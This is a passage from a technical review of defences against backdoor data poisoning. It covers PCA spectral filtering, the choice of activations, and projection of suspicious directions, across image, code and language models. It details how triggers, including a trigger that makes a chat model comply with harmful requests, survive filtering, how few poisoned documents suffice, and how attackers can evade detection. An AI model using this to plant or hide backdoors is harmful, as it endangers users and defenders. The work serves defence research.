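| Road signs | 105 of 800 | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Road signs | 215 of 800 | 97.1% | 75.7% |

The filter removed less than half of the poison on ImageNet and less than 30% on the road signs, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time in every case. Removing more poison usually lowered the attack success rate further, but not always. The rate fell by 19 points in the run that removed 163 images and by only 3 points in the run that removed 174.

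Part of the failure comes from the small removal budget. The filter deleted 15% of 1,200 images, or 180, so even a perfect ranking would have removed only 45% of the poison. In the best ImageNet run, 174 of the 180 deleted images must have been poisoned. The algorithm by Tran and colleagues, given an accurate guess of the number of poisoned images, would have deleted 600, so these results don't show how well the filter would work with its usual budget.

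But the ranking was often bad too. Random deletion would have caught about 60 of the 400 poisoned ImageNet images and 120 of the 800 poisoned road signs, and the filter caught fewer in four of the 13 runs. When Wang and colleagues used their own detector, which found more than 95% of the poison on average, the ASR after retraining was 0% to 13%.

### Can filtering make an attack stronger?

In three of those runs, the ASR rose after filtering. Hayase and colleagues saw larger rises with a single-pixel trigger, from 62.7% to 83.4% with 125 poisoned images and from 33.1% to 51.9% with 62. The filter removed no poison in either case. They attribute the rises to the loss of clean images, which made the poison a larger share of the class.

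The change in the poison rate is too small to explain a 21-point rise in ASR. With 125 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, the poison is 2.44% of the class. Deleting 188 clean images raises that to 2.53%, the same as adding five poisoned images to the original class. Going by the curve, five more poisoned images should raise the ASR by about one point.

Chance is a better explanation, because each figure comes from a single trained network. The same tables also include several networks trained on almost the same poison. In the runs below, the PCA filter removed none of the poisoned images, and a version of activation clustering removed at most 16 of them.

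| Attack | Poisoned images | ASR, no defence | ASR after PCA filter | ASR after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| One pixel | 62 | 33.1% | 51.9% | 29.7% |
| Two pixels | 125 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 32.5% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| One sine wave | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% |
| One sine wave | 62 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 72.2% |

With three pixels, the ASR fell by 27 points after the filter deleted only clean images, so losing clean images doesn't consistently help the attacker. Results vary most where the attack is only partly working, which is also where the curve is steepest. The sine wave, which the network learns more easily, gives similar figures each time. The 62.7% for 125 images with one pixel may have been unusually low, since the other two networks in that row were both above 83%.

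Training without the most unusual deer images, which the filter deletes, might make the network rely more on the pixel. But filtering did not noticeably raise the ASR in four other pairs of classes where it removed none of the 125 single-pixel images. The ASR fell by nine points in one pair and changed by less than one point in the other three.

The explanation based on poison's share of the target class is more plausible for ImageNet, where that share was a third. In the run that removed no poison, deleting 180 clean images would have raised the share from 33% to 39%. All three of Wang and colleagues' increases came from runs where the filter did worse than random deletion. But the increases were only 2 to 6 points, so they could easily be chance too.

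### Does it help to filter again?

A defender could run the filter a second time on the remaining data. This can work when ordinary variation hides the poison, but it also removes many clean images.

In the earlier two-dimensional example with 1,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, the first pass deletes the 75 images farthest out on the wrong axis. If the clean activations follow a bell curve, this reduces the variance on that axis from 9 to about 6.2, which is still more than the 5.75 on the axis that separates the poison. A second pass reduces it to about 4.7, so the third pass uses the right axis and removes the remaining 42 or so poisoned images. Together, the three passes delete about 175 of the 950 clean images, or 18%. With ten independent axes as wide as the first, the defender would have to delete roughly 60% of the class before the filter switched to the right axis.

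The defender also doesn't know when to stop filtering. A fourth pass in the example would delete only clean images, and the defender couldn't tell this from the procedure. SPECTRE avoids most of this loss because it uses repeated passes only to estimate the clean covariance.

Retraining the network between passes may not help either. The filter caught 103 single-pixel trucks when there were 250, and none when there were 125. If a first pass left 250, a second might leave about 150, and a third would probably find very little. The attack still works well with about 150. Repeated filtering can't stop an attack that still works when too little poison remains for the filter to find.

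Thebaud and colleagues got somewhat better results by adding a second pass to their method, which doesn't use PCA. They used the first pass's result to learn a projection that separates the classes better, then examined all the original data again. The number of remaining poisoned recordings fell from about 23 to 15, and the share of clean recordings deleted fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. A first pass seems more useful for learning a better projection than for deleting data.

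### What an evaluation has to measure

Recall alone doesn't show whether a defence worked, because it doesn't measure how many poisoned examples remain. *RPP* (2026) reports that the PCA filter found between 12% and 93% of the poison across ten attacks. If 5,000 images were poisoned, 93% recall would still leave 350, more than enough for any of the CIFAR-10 attacks in the first table. Tests on code models likewise found only a weak correlation between recall and the ASR after retraining.

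Very high recall is stronger evidence that a filter has stopped the attack. Yang and colleagues report that their detector, SCR, found at least 98% of the poison in every setting they tested. That would leave at most 20 of 1,000 poisoned images, too few for most of the attacks here to work. But the 11 surviving claps show that even with recall this high, it is still necessary to retrain the model and test it with the trigger.

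The AUROC can be even more misleading. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, poisoned 235 of 4,708 chest X-rays. PCA scores had an AUROC of 0.94, which the software labelled "excellent", but the 235 highest-scoring images included only 31% of the poisoned ones. An AUROC of 0.94 means that, on average, about 6% of the clean images score higher than a poisoned one. With 4,473 clean images, that is about 268, more than the total number of poisoned images.

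Deleting those 235 images would leave about 162 poisoned X-rays. Tamang didn't retrain the model after removal. In a separate test, though, a 1% poisoning rate (about 47 images) gave an attack success rate of 98.9%, so the attack would almost certainly have survived.

A convincing evaluation therefore has to report the ASR after retraining, alongside the ASR without a defence and the baseline for a clean model. It should also give the number of poisoned examples left and the removal budget, because without them readers can't tell whether a failure like the one on ImageNet came from the ranking or the budget. Recall and AUROC can still help explain why a defence failed.

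The ASR also has to be averaged over several training runs. Thebaud and colleagues repeated one filtering ten times, leaving 54 poisoned recordings each time, and the ASR had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. With that much variation, two single runs would differ by more than 8 points about a third of the time by chance. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to 2.6 points.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of runs. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, mostly against simple visible patches with false labels. Researchers almost never tested defences against attackers who knew about them. The PCA filter does best against these simple attacks, so even an average over many seeds could make it look much safer than it is.

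## Does PCA filtering work on language and code models?

PCA filters have removed nearly all the poison from some code models, but the settings that worked varied so much between attacks that a defender would have trouble choosing them. A model that writes free text has no classes to filter within, and it computes a separate activation vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so the defender has to decide which vectors to use. Most of these models are also pretrained on a large general dataset, so their activations already vary with topic, style and length before fine-tuning on the suspect data begins.

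### Filtering without classes

A model that summarises code gives almost every input a different output, so the defender has to run PCA on the whole training set at once.

Running PCA on the whole dataset instead of one class weakens the signal. In the airplane attack, 500 poisoned images make up 9.1% of the images labeled "bird" but only 1% of the whole dataset, so the variance they add, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, falls by a factor of about eight. The ordinary variation also grows, because it includes the differences between birds, trucks and frogs. In a dataset of code, the top component might reflect function length rather than poisoning.

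Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted the filter to code models. They trained models to predict a function's name from its code, using about 490,000 Java functions or 408,000 Python functions. The triggers were pieces of dead code, either the same line every time (a fixed trigger) or a randomly generated "if" or "while" block whose condition never holds (a grammatical trigger). The backdoor made the model either name every triggered function "create entry" or put "new" in front of the correct name.

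They scored each function by the length of its projection onto the top ten principal components, then deleted the highest-scoring functions, removing a share of the whole dataset equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. One component often wasn't enough, which they suggest is because an inserted block of code changes the activations in several directions. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) gives a similar reason why a single component may not be enough. Using more components usually raised recall, though not steadily.

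### Which activations to use

The choice of activation vector mattered even more. The table shows recall for the fixed trigger on Java functions. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads code one token at a time, and code2seq reads paths through the code's syntax tree.

| Vector used for PCA | LSTM, name replaced (5% poison) | LSTM, "new" added (10%) | code2seq, name replaced (5%) | code2seq, "new" added (10%) |
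|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input embedding | 3.2% | 2.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Encoder output | 100% | 97.2% | 17.6% | 31.9% |
| Average context vector | 100% | 4.8% | 97.5% | 41.2% |
| Most unusual context vector | 100% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 97.7% |

Filtering on input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before it processes them, did worse than random deletion, which would have found 7.5% of the poison at the lower poisoning rate and 15% at the higher one. Filtering on the encoder output, which summarises the whole function, worked for the LSTM but not for code2seq. In code2seq, that output is an average over many paths, so an inserted line barely affects it.

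Each context vector summarises the parts of the input that matter for one word of the output. When the backdoor only added "new", averaging these vectors cut the LSTM's recall from 98.6% to 4.8%, probably because the trigger strongly affected one output word and averaging diluted that effect.

The most unusual context vector failed at lower poisoning rates, although it looks like the safe choice in this table. With 1% poison and a replaced name, filtering on it found none of the poisoned functions for the Java LSTM with either trigger. Filtering on the encoder output found 99.6% with the fixed trigger but only 3.9% with the grammatical one. For code2seq at 1%, the encoder output found none, while context vectors found 64.5% and 34.2% for the same two triggers. A defender therefore could not have chosen what to filter on by testing only one of these models.

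Some attacks also still worked after filtering removed nearly all of the poison. In two attacks on code2seq with 5% poison, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi removed 96.9% and 96.0% of the poisoned functions, which left roughly 800 and 1,030. The ASR after retraining was 2.2% in the first case and 31.6% in the second.

Still, with the better choice of vector and at least 5% poison, the filter removed over 90% of the poison in every attack and usually cut the ASR to almost zero. These networks were trained from scratch, and filtering did worse in later tests on pretrained models.

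### Retuning the filter for pretrained models

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models pretrained on code, on describing Python functions in English. They used fixed and grammatical triggers, plus adaptive ones that rename variables according to the surrounding code. Poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of 100%, even with 1% poison.

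They tried 28 filter settings against each of the nine attacks, 252 combinations in all. The settings combined seven numbers of components from 1 to 50, activations from either model, and deletion of 10% or 15% of the data. They compared the best result with the usual setting from earlier work, ten components and a removal budget of 1.5 times the poison:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, usual setting | ASR, best setting |
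|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that retuning lowered the ASR by an average of 41.67 points in those six. But the ASR fell in only five of them, by an average of 50 points. The sixth appears to be the adaptive attack at 1%, where both settings gave 0%.

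The most striking case is the grammatical attack at a 5% poisoning rate, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 4.3%. Some of that drop may come from deleting more data, since the usual rule deletes 7.5% at this poisoning rate and the alternatives delete at least 10%. The best of 28 results also tends to look good partly by luck, and Le and colleagues could pick it only because they had the trigger and could measure the ASR. Across all settings and attacks, the ASR after filtering averaged about 73%.

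The filter did best against the rarest poison, partly because of the removal budget. With 1% poison, deleting 10% of the data removes ten times as many examples as the attacker added, so the ranking can be fairly rough. With 10% poison, even a filter that finds 90% of it leaves as much as the 1% attacks started with, which was enough for them to work every time.

### How many components?

The best number of components seemed to depend on the poisoning rate. The table gives the average ASR after filtering, with 95% confidence intervals:

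| Poisoning rate | 1 to 3 components | 10 to 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

Most attacks survived whichever number of components Le and colleagues used, and the intervals overlap almost completely at both 1% and the higher rates. More components did better at 1%, which fits the earlier explanation of masking. Fewer did better at higher rates, which would make sense if the extra components contained mostly ordinary variation and diluted the score.

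It is less clear whether CodeBERT's or CodeT5's activations work better for filtering. Using CodeBERT's gave a lower ASR against fixed and grammatical triggers, and using CodeT5's gave a lower ASR against adaptive ones, but the intervals were wide. The averages in this comparison also imply an overall ASR of 89%, while the study's other tables give 73% for what should be the same runs.

The poisoned examples that the filter missed suggest that ordinary features of code interfere with it. With CodeBERT's activations, the poisoned functions it missed were longer than those it caught (164 tokens against 126 in the 5% attack), but with CodeT5's they were shorter (44 against 59). Whether the filter detects the same trigger can therefore depend on how a model represents length and complexity, which are unrelated to the attack.

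### A cheaper measure of success

Measuring the ASR requires retraining a model for every setting, so researchers often use recall instead. Le and colleagues compared recall with the attack's failure rate using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put results in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 overall, but it was 0.86 with 1% poison and close to zero at 5% and 10%.

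They propose the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the remaining examples that are clean. For a filter that has recall $R$ and deletes a share $r$ of the dataset,

$$\text{NPV} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon(1-R)}{1-r}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Its correlation with the attack's failure rate was 0.76. Unlike recall, NPV takes account of how much poison there was to begin with. If a filter deletes 10% of the data and has a recall of 90%, poison makes up 0.1% of what remains when the original rate was 1%, and 1.1% when it was 10%.

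This advantage should mostly disappear when every run has the same poisoning rate. At a fixed rate and a fixed number of deletions, NPV ranks filters exactly as recall does. Yet at 5% poisoning the study reports correlations of 0.57 for NPV and −0.05 for recall, and the small difference between deleting 10% and 15% can't explain that gap. Perhaps the actual number of poisoned functions differed between attacks with the same nominal rate.

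### Could a defender choose the right setting?

NPV reduces the work of running experiments but doesn't help a defender, because calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Le and colleagues suggest estimating the poisoning rate from test scores instead. They measured the quality of the descriptions with BLEU, which counts the overlap between generated and reference text. A clean model scored 17.7. When 10% of both the training and the test data was poisoned, the score rose to about 26 because the model reproduced the attacker's text so well. At 1%, the score was between 17.4 and 19.5. A defender would use few components if the score was far above published scores, and many if it wasn't.

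This works only if the defender has a published score for similar clean data and the attacker has also poisoned the test set. The large jump also depends on an attack that a defender could find just by counting repeated descriptions, because every poisoned function had the description "This function is load from the disk safely." At the rates where the test would recommend few components, that choice made little measurable difference.

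The more useful advice is to use at least ten components by default, since a careful attacker would probably keep the poisoning rate low. But a test on a newer model gives little support even for this. Le and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, then compared ten components with fifty, the number tuned to the known attack. The fixed attack had an ASR of 100% with either setting. Going from ten components to fifty reduced the ASR of the grammatical attack from 100% to 50%, and that of the adaptive attack from 25% to 12.5%.

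These improvements may be due to chance. In both cases the NPV was almost identical before and after tuning, so the filter left about the same amount of poison. All the ASRs are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that they came from very few test examples. Ten components stopped every 1% attack in the main experiment but failed against two of the three here. In the grammatical case, the NPV implies that the filter removed about 96% of the poison.

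### A poisoned chat model

PCA has a similar problem with rare triggers in a chat model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. The attacker had poisoned its reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that uses people's judgements of a model's answers.

They collected 313 harmful prompts, asked GPT-4.1 to write a similarly worded harmless prompt for each, and also added the trigger to the harmful ones. For each prompt, they joined the activations from every layer at the start of the model's answer into one vector. When they ran PCA on all the ordinary prompts and all 313 triggered ones, the first two components separated the triggered prompts, but these components did not separate them when only 10 triggered prompts were included.

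The second case was harder because the triggered share fell from 33% to 1.6%, which, by the covariance formula, reduces the variance that the trigger adds by a factor of about 14. The other prompts were still split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. To add as much variance as that split, the trigger would have to move the activations about four times as far as the difference between a harmful and a harmless request. That difference is probably large in the activations of a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests.

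This evidence comes from one model and two plots, and the aim was to detect triggered prompts while the model runs, not to clean its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and others for finding concepts in activations. PCA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%. Labelling every example positive would make the score fall almost as far, from 0.667 to 0.020, so PCA was only slightly better than this trivial rule even on the balanced data.

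Zhong and Raghunathan's method looks for unusual directions in the difference between the weights of the fine-tuned model and its base model. Because the directions come from the weights, they don't depend on how many triggered prompts the defender has. Across five poisoned models, the method detected at least 98.7% of triggered prompts with a false alarm rate below 2%. A simpler method, which measured how much the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the base model's, detected over 96% in two of the models but only 12% to 52% in the others. Their method requires access to the base model, and it flags prompts rather than training examples.

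Activations can still reveal rare poison when the defender has something to compare them with. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) passes differences in hidden activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features, and reports an AUROC of 1.000 with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. But the method tests whether a whole model is contaminated, so it can't identify which examples to delete. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can defeat comparisons based on ordinary text by training the model to behave like its base model whenever the trigger is absent.

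### When the number of poisoned documents stays the same

All of these tests use poisoning rates of at least 1%, but an attack on a large language model can work at a far lower rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. From the poisoned documents, the models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

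With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an ASR of 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

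This is bad for PCA, whose signal depends on the poisoned share. The condition from Tran and colleagues' proof is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. If an attacker needs a fixed number $p$ of poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, then $\varepsilon = p/n$, and the condition becomes

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6n}{p}}$$

The required distance between the groups grows with the square root of the dataset, while the attacker does no extra work. The table applies this to Souly and colleagues' experiments, with the share of tokens standing in for $\varepsilon$ in the last two rows:

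| Training data | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share (ε) | Distance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 90 | 9% | 8σ |
| 10,000 fine-tuning examples | 90 | 0.9% | 26σ |
| 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 90 | 0.09% | 82σ |
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0035% | 410σ |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% | 1,930σ |

The condition is stricter than necessary, as the airplane attack showed, but a looser one has the same problem. If the trigger moves activations in a direction with little ordinary variation, the groups still have to be about $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart for that direction to become the top component, which is 790σ in the last row. In a layer with 5,000 neurons, clean vectors typically lie no more than about 71σ from their mean, so a defender could find poisoned examples 790σ away by their distance alone, without PCA.

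Whitening would reduce the ordinary variation, but the conditions for SPECTRE's guarantee get harder to meet as the corpus grows. The guarantee requires about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples in $d$ dimensions, where $\varepsilon = p/n$ is the fraction of the $n$ examples that are poisoned. It therefore applies only if the attacker has added at least about $d\sqrt{n}$ poisoned examples. For 60 dimensions and 100 million documents, that is 600,000, while the attack needs only 250.

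The ranking would also have to be very precise. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens is roughly 155 million documents. A filter with the usual budget would delete 375 of them, so it would have to rank the poison above all but about one in a million clean documents. The defender would also have to pretrain the model twice, once before filtering and once after.

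A constant number helps the defender somewhat, because 100 poisoned documents weren't enough, so removing 150 of the 250 should stop the attack. But an attacker can compensate by adding more, and even 500 documents are a tiny share of the corpus.

The experiments also leave some doubt about how dangerous such backdoors are in practice. The poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which a filter for improbable text would probably catch, though a subtler attack could use fluent text. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell below 30%. But those examples directly contradicted the backdoor behavior, and a defender who doesn't know the backdoor couldn't target it so precisely.

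PCA filtering is therefore most likely to work on small fine-tuning datasets. For larger ones, a defender could recover some of the signal by filtering each source separately. If all 250 poisoned documents came from a website that supplied 10,000, the poisoned share there would be 2.5% and the required distance about 15σ. Splitting the data at random wouldn't help, because each part would contain roughly the same share of poison.

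Other filters for fine-tuning data use different signals. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) study models that take both images and text, and measure how much attention the model pays to its instructions, the image and the user's question. They too found that poisoned examples were often too rare to form a visible group of their own. *GradSentry* (2026) scores each example from its gradient, which is the change the example would make to the model's weights, so the score itself doesn't depend on how many other examples are poisoned.

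## Can suspicious directions be removed while the model runs?

A PCA filter needs the training data and a second training run. A company that downloads a finished model may have neither the data nor the means to retrain, but it can still change the activations as the model computes them. Activation projection finds the directions in which a trigger moves the activations, then subtracts most of every input's activation along those directions, without changing the weights.

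### How the projection works

The defender needs some clean inputs and some inputs that contain the trigger. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean inputs through the model and average their activation vectors at one layer.
2. Run the triggered inputs through the model and subtract that average from each of their vectors.
3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix, and make its top $k$ right singular vectors the columns of a matrix $V$.
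4. From then on, replace the activation vector $h$ of every input with

$$h' = h - \gamma\,VV^\top h$$

The product $V^\top h$ lists how far $h$ extends along each of the $k$ directions. Multiplying by $V$ turns the list back into a vector, and $\gamma$ sets how much of that vector to subtract. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes all of $h$'s component along the chosen directions.

In the earlier example with two neurons, the grey pixel raises neuron B from 0 to 10 and doesn't affect neuron A. The top singular vector lies along neuron B, so a projection with $\gamma = 0.78$ reduces neuron B's activation from 10 to 2.2. For a real bird, neuron B is already at 0, so the projection doesn't change the activations. The poisoning rate doesn't matter in the same way as it does for a PCA filter, because the defender chooses how many triggered inputs to use.

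### The trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy

Chatterjee and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*. Each attack used two to eight triggers with the same target class. With $k = 18$ and $\gamma = 0.78$ at the last convolutional layer, the attack success rate fell from 94.2–99.8% to an average of 2.07%. They report that clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.24 points across six networks. The projection took less than 0.07 milliseconds per call.

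They also varied the number of directions for a ResNet18 with four triggers:

| Directions removed (k) | Share of the differences captured | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 94.21% | 50.25% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 94.12% | 1.92% |
| 18 | 62.2% | 94.04% | 1.15% |
| 50 | 78.1% | 92.00% | 1.15% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 57.00% | 1.15% |

Removing one direction left half of the attack working, while removing ten stopped nearly all of it. Removing more than 18 only lowers accuracy, by two points at 50 directions and 37 points at 100.

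Accuracy falls because ordinary features share the directions that the projection removes. Suppose that wings move the activations along a unit vector $u$. After the projection, the share of that movement left along $u$ is

$$1 - \gamma\,\lVert V^\top u\rVert^2$$

If $u$ is perpendicular to every removed direction, the feature is unchanged. If $u$ is a combination of the removed directions, only 22% of the feature remains at $\gamma = 0.78$. Removing more directions can increase their overlap with $u$ but never reduce it.

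The method probably makes this worse by comparing each triggered image with the average clean image. The difference then includes both the trigger's effect and everything else that distinguishes that particular airplane from the average. Four triggers that each moved every image by a fixed amount would need only four directions, so many of the 100 directions probably describe ordinary variation between images, which the network needs to tell classes apart. Subtracting the activations of the same image without the trigger would cancel much of that variation.

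### How reliable are the CIFAR-10 results?

The defender in these experiments already has inputs that contain the attacker's triggers, which Chatterjee and colleagues call a near-oracle assumption. They relaxed this assumption by computing $V$ from four trigger types and testing on four others. The ASR was 2.14% on the unseen triggers and 0.85% on the seen ones.

The result is encouraging, but all the triggers had the same target class, so they may have pushed the activations in similar directions. The defender also still had triggered inputs for the network under attack, so the test doesn't show what a defender could do without them. Clean accuracy was 91.20% in the test on unseen triggers and 92.35% in the test on seen ones, which is odd because the same projection should give the same accuracy on clean images whichever triggers are tested afterwards.

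Other accuracy figures are inconsistent too. For ResNet18 with four triggers at 5% poisoning each, accuracy is 94.04% in the rank table and 98.37% in the main results. The first figure comes from 5,000 validation images and the second from the test set, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of four points. The averages before and after projection imply a mean loss of about 1.35 points, not 1.24. MobileNetV2 lost almost nothing, while ViT-Small, a vision transformer, lost about 4.3 points.

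The results at high poisoning rates are harder to believe. Each trigger poisons its own share of the training set, so eight triggers at 10% each would leave only 10,000 clean images out of 50,000. A network trained on so few clean images should do noticeably worse, yet ResNet18 had a clean accuracy of 98.00% in that setting and 97.98% with eight triggers at 1% each.

These rates also make the comparison with the PCA filter less informative:

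| Network | Clean accuracy, PCA filter | Clean accuracy, projection | ASR, PCA filter | ASR, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.85% | 98.25% | 12.40% | 1.33% |
| VGG16 | 92.10% | 93.65% | 14.80% | 1.82% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.30% | 91.76% | 16.50% | 1.61% |
| AlexNet | 87.50% | 89.76% | 18.20% | 2.58% |

Projection did better on both measures for every network. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the filter's higher ASR to its use of a single direction against several triggers. But the PCA filter also relies on poisoned images being a minority of the target class, and they would outnumber clean ones in 14 of the 21 combinations of trigger count and poisoning rate. A defence that unlearns the backdoor and then prunes neurons came much closer to projection, with an ASR between 1.9% and 3.0%.

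### A single direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, needed only one direction for most attacks. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a running vector for each patch, to which every layer adds its output. They took the average difference between triggered and clean versions of the same images, scaled it to a unit vector $r$, and changed each matrix $W$ that writes to the running vectors:

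$$W' = W - rr^\top W$$

This has the same effect as projecting the output of each of those matrices with $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, but the defender has to do it only once. The edit was tested on 33 backdoored models from BackdoorBench. The last column gives the share of triggered images that the edited models classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images correct after |
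|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 64.7% |

The edit reduced the ASR to below 5% for every attack except the blended pattern on CIFAR-100. The models lost less than one point of clean accuracy on average, so a loss as large as ViT-Small's 4.3 points is probably avoidable in transformers. Removing one direction instead of 18, and comparing each image with its own clean version, may explain much of the difference.

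On CIFAR-100, the edited models misclassified almost half of the triggered images (last column), compared with 22% of clean ones, a problem that the ASR does not show. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting the image.

They also tried subtracting the average difference at a single layer while the model ran. This worked less well, with 53.8% of triggered images classified correctly. They had not tuned it, and later layers may have added back some of the trigger signal. They don't present either method as a defence, because both require the trigger.

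### Backdoors and refusals in language models

In a chat model, the directions a backdoor uses can overlap with those that make the model refuse harmful requests. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found this overlap in a backdoored Qwen3-4B model. Removing the backdoor direction made the model answer more harmful requests. A test of ordinary accuracy might not reveal this change.

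Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor direction $b$ while protecting four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$. It first finds the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions, then uses that part to change the weights:

$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

After the change, $b^\top W' = 0$, so the matrix's output no longer has a component along $b$. Since $u$ is perpendicular to every column of $R$, the outputs along the refusal directions stay the same. But the edit gets larger the more $b$ overlaps with those directions. If 90% of the squared length of $b$ lies in the refusal directions, the edit is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no overlap.

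Kim and colleagues report the lowest average attack success rate among the defences they tested, with 0% for attacks that insert malicious code. They assume the defender already knows the trigger.

A backdoor's direction doesn't always overlap with one the model normally uses. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model backdoored to switch from English to French when its input contains a certain Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was perpendicular to the direction that normally represents French, so a defender looking for French there would have missed it.

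### Finding the directions without the trigger

Defenders usually don't have the trigger, so several methods try to estimate its directions from clean data. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studies LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to specialise a language model. An adapter adds $BAx$ to a layer's output, where $x$ is the layer's input and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. Replacing $B$ with $(I - uu^\top)B$ permanently removes the direction $u$ from the adapter's output.

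Removing directions estimated from triggered prompts reduced the ASR from 60.4% to 0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Adding harmless phrases such as "thank you" to clean prompts gave directions that worked just as well. These adapters have only eight directions per module, and almost any change to the prompt has a strong effect along the strongest one, which the backdoor also mostly used.

The method failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where it reduced the attack success rate only from 17.5% to 16.2%. Fu and Gao expect that removing one direction will fail when an adapter spreads the backdoor across all of its directions.

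Using the strongest direction also makes overlap likely. In the Qwen adapter, the squared cosine between the main backdoor direction and the main direction for clean prompts averaged 0.547, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. Fu and Gao tried to protect the clean direction with what they describe as a reproduction of NEEDLE, but the ASR was still 27.5%. However, their version uses an ordinary projection along $u$, which leaves part of $b$ in place, while Kim and colleagues' formula removes $b$ from the output completely. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the published method works on adapters.

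Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, look for the backdoor in the weights instead. They fine-tune the original model on a few clean examples for 2 to 16 steps and compare the resulting weight changes with those in the suspect model. In each of six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the suspect model's five main directions were within 30° of the clean ones, but one was more than 70° away. They remove directions that differ by more than 50° and report an ASR near zero with no loss of ordinary performance. The method requires the original weights, which the defender may not have.

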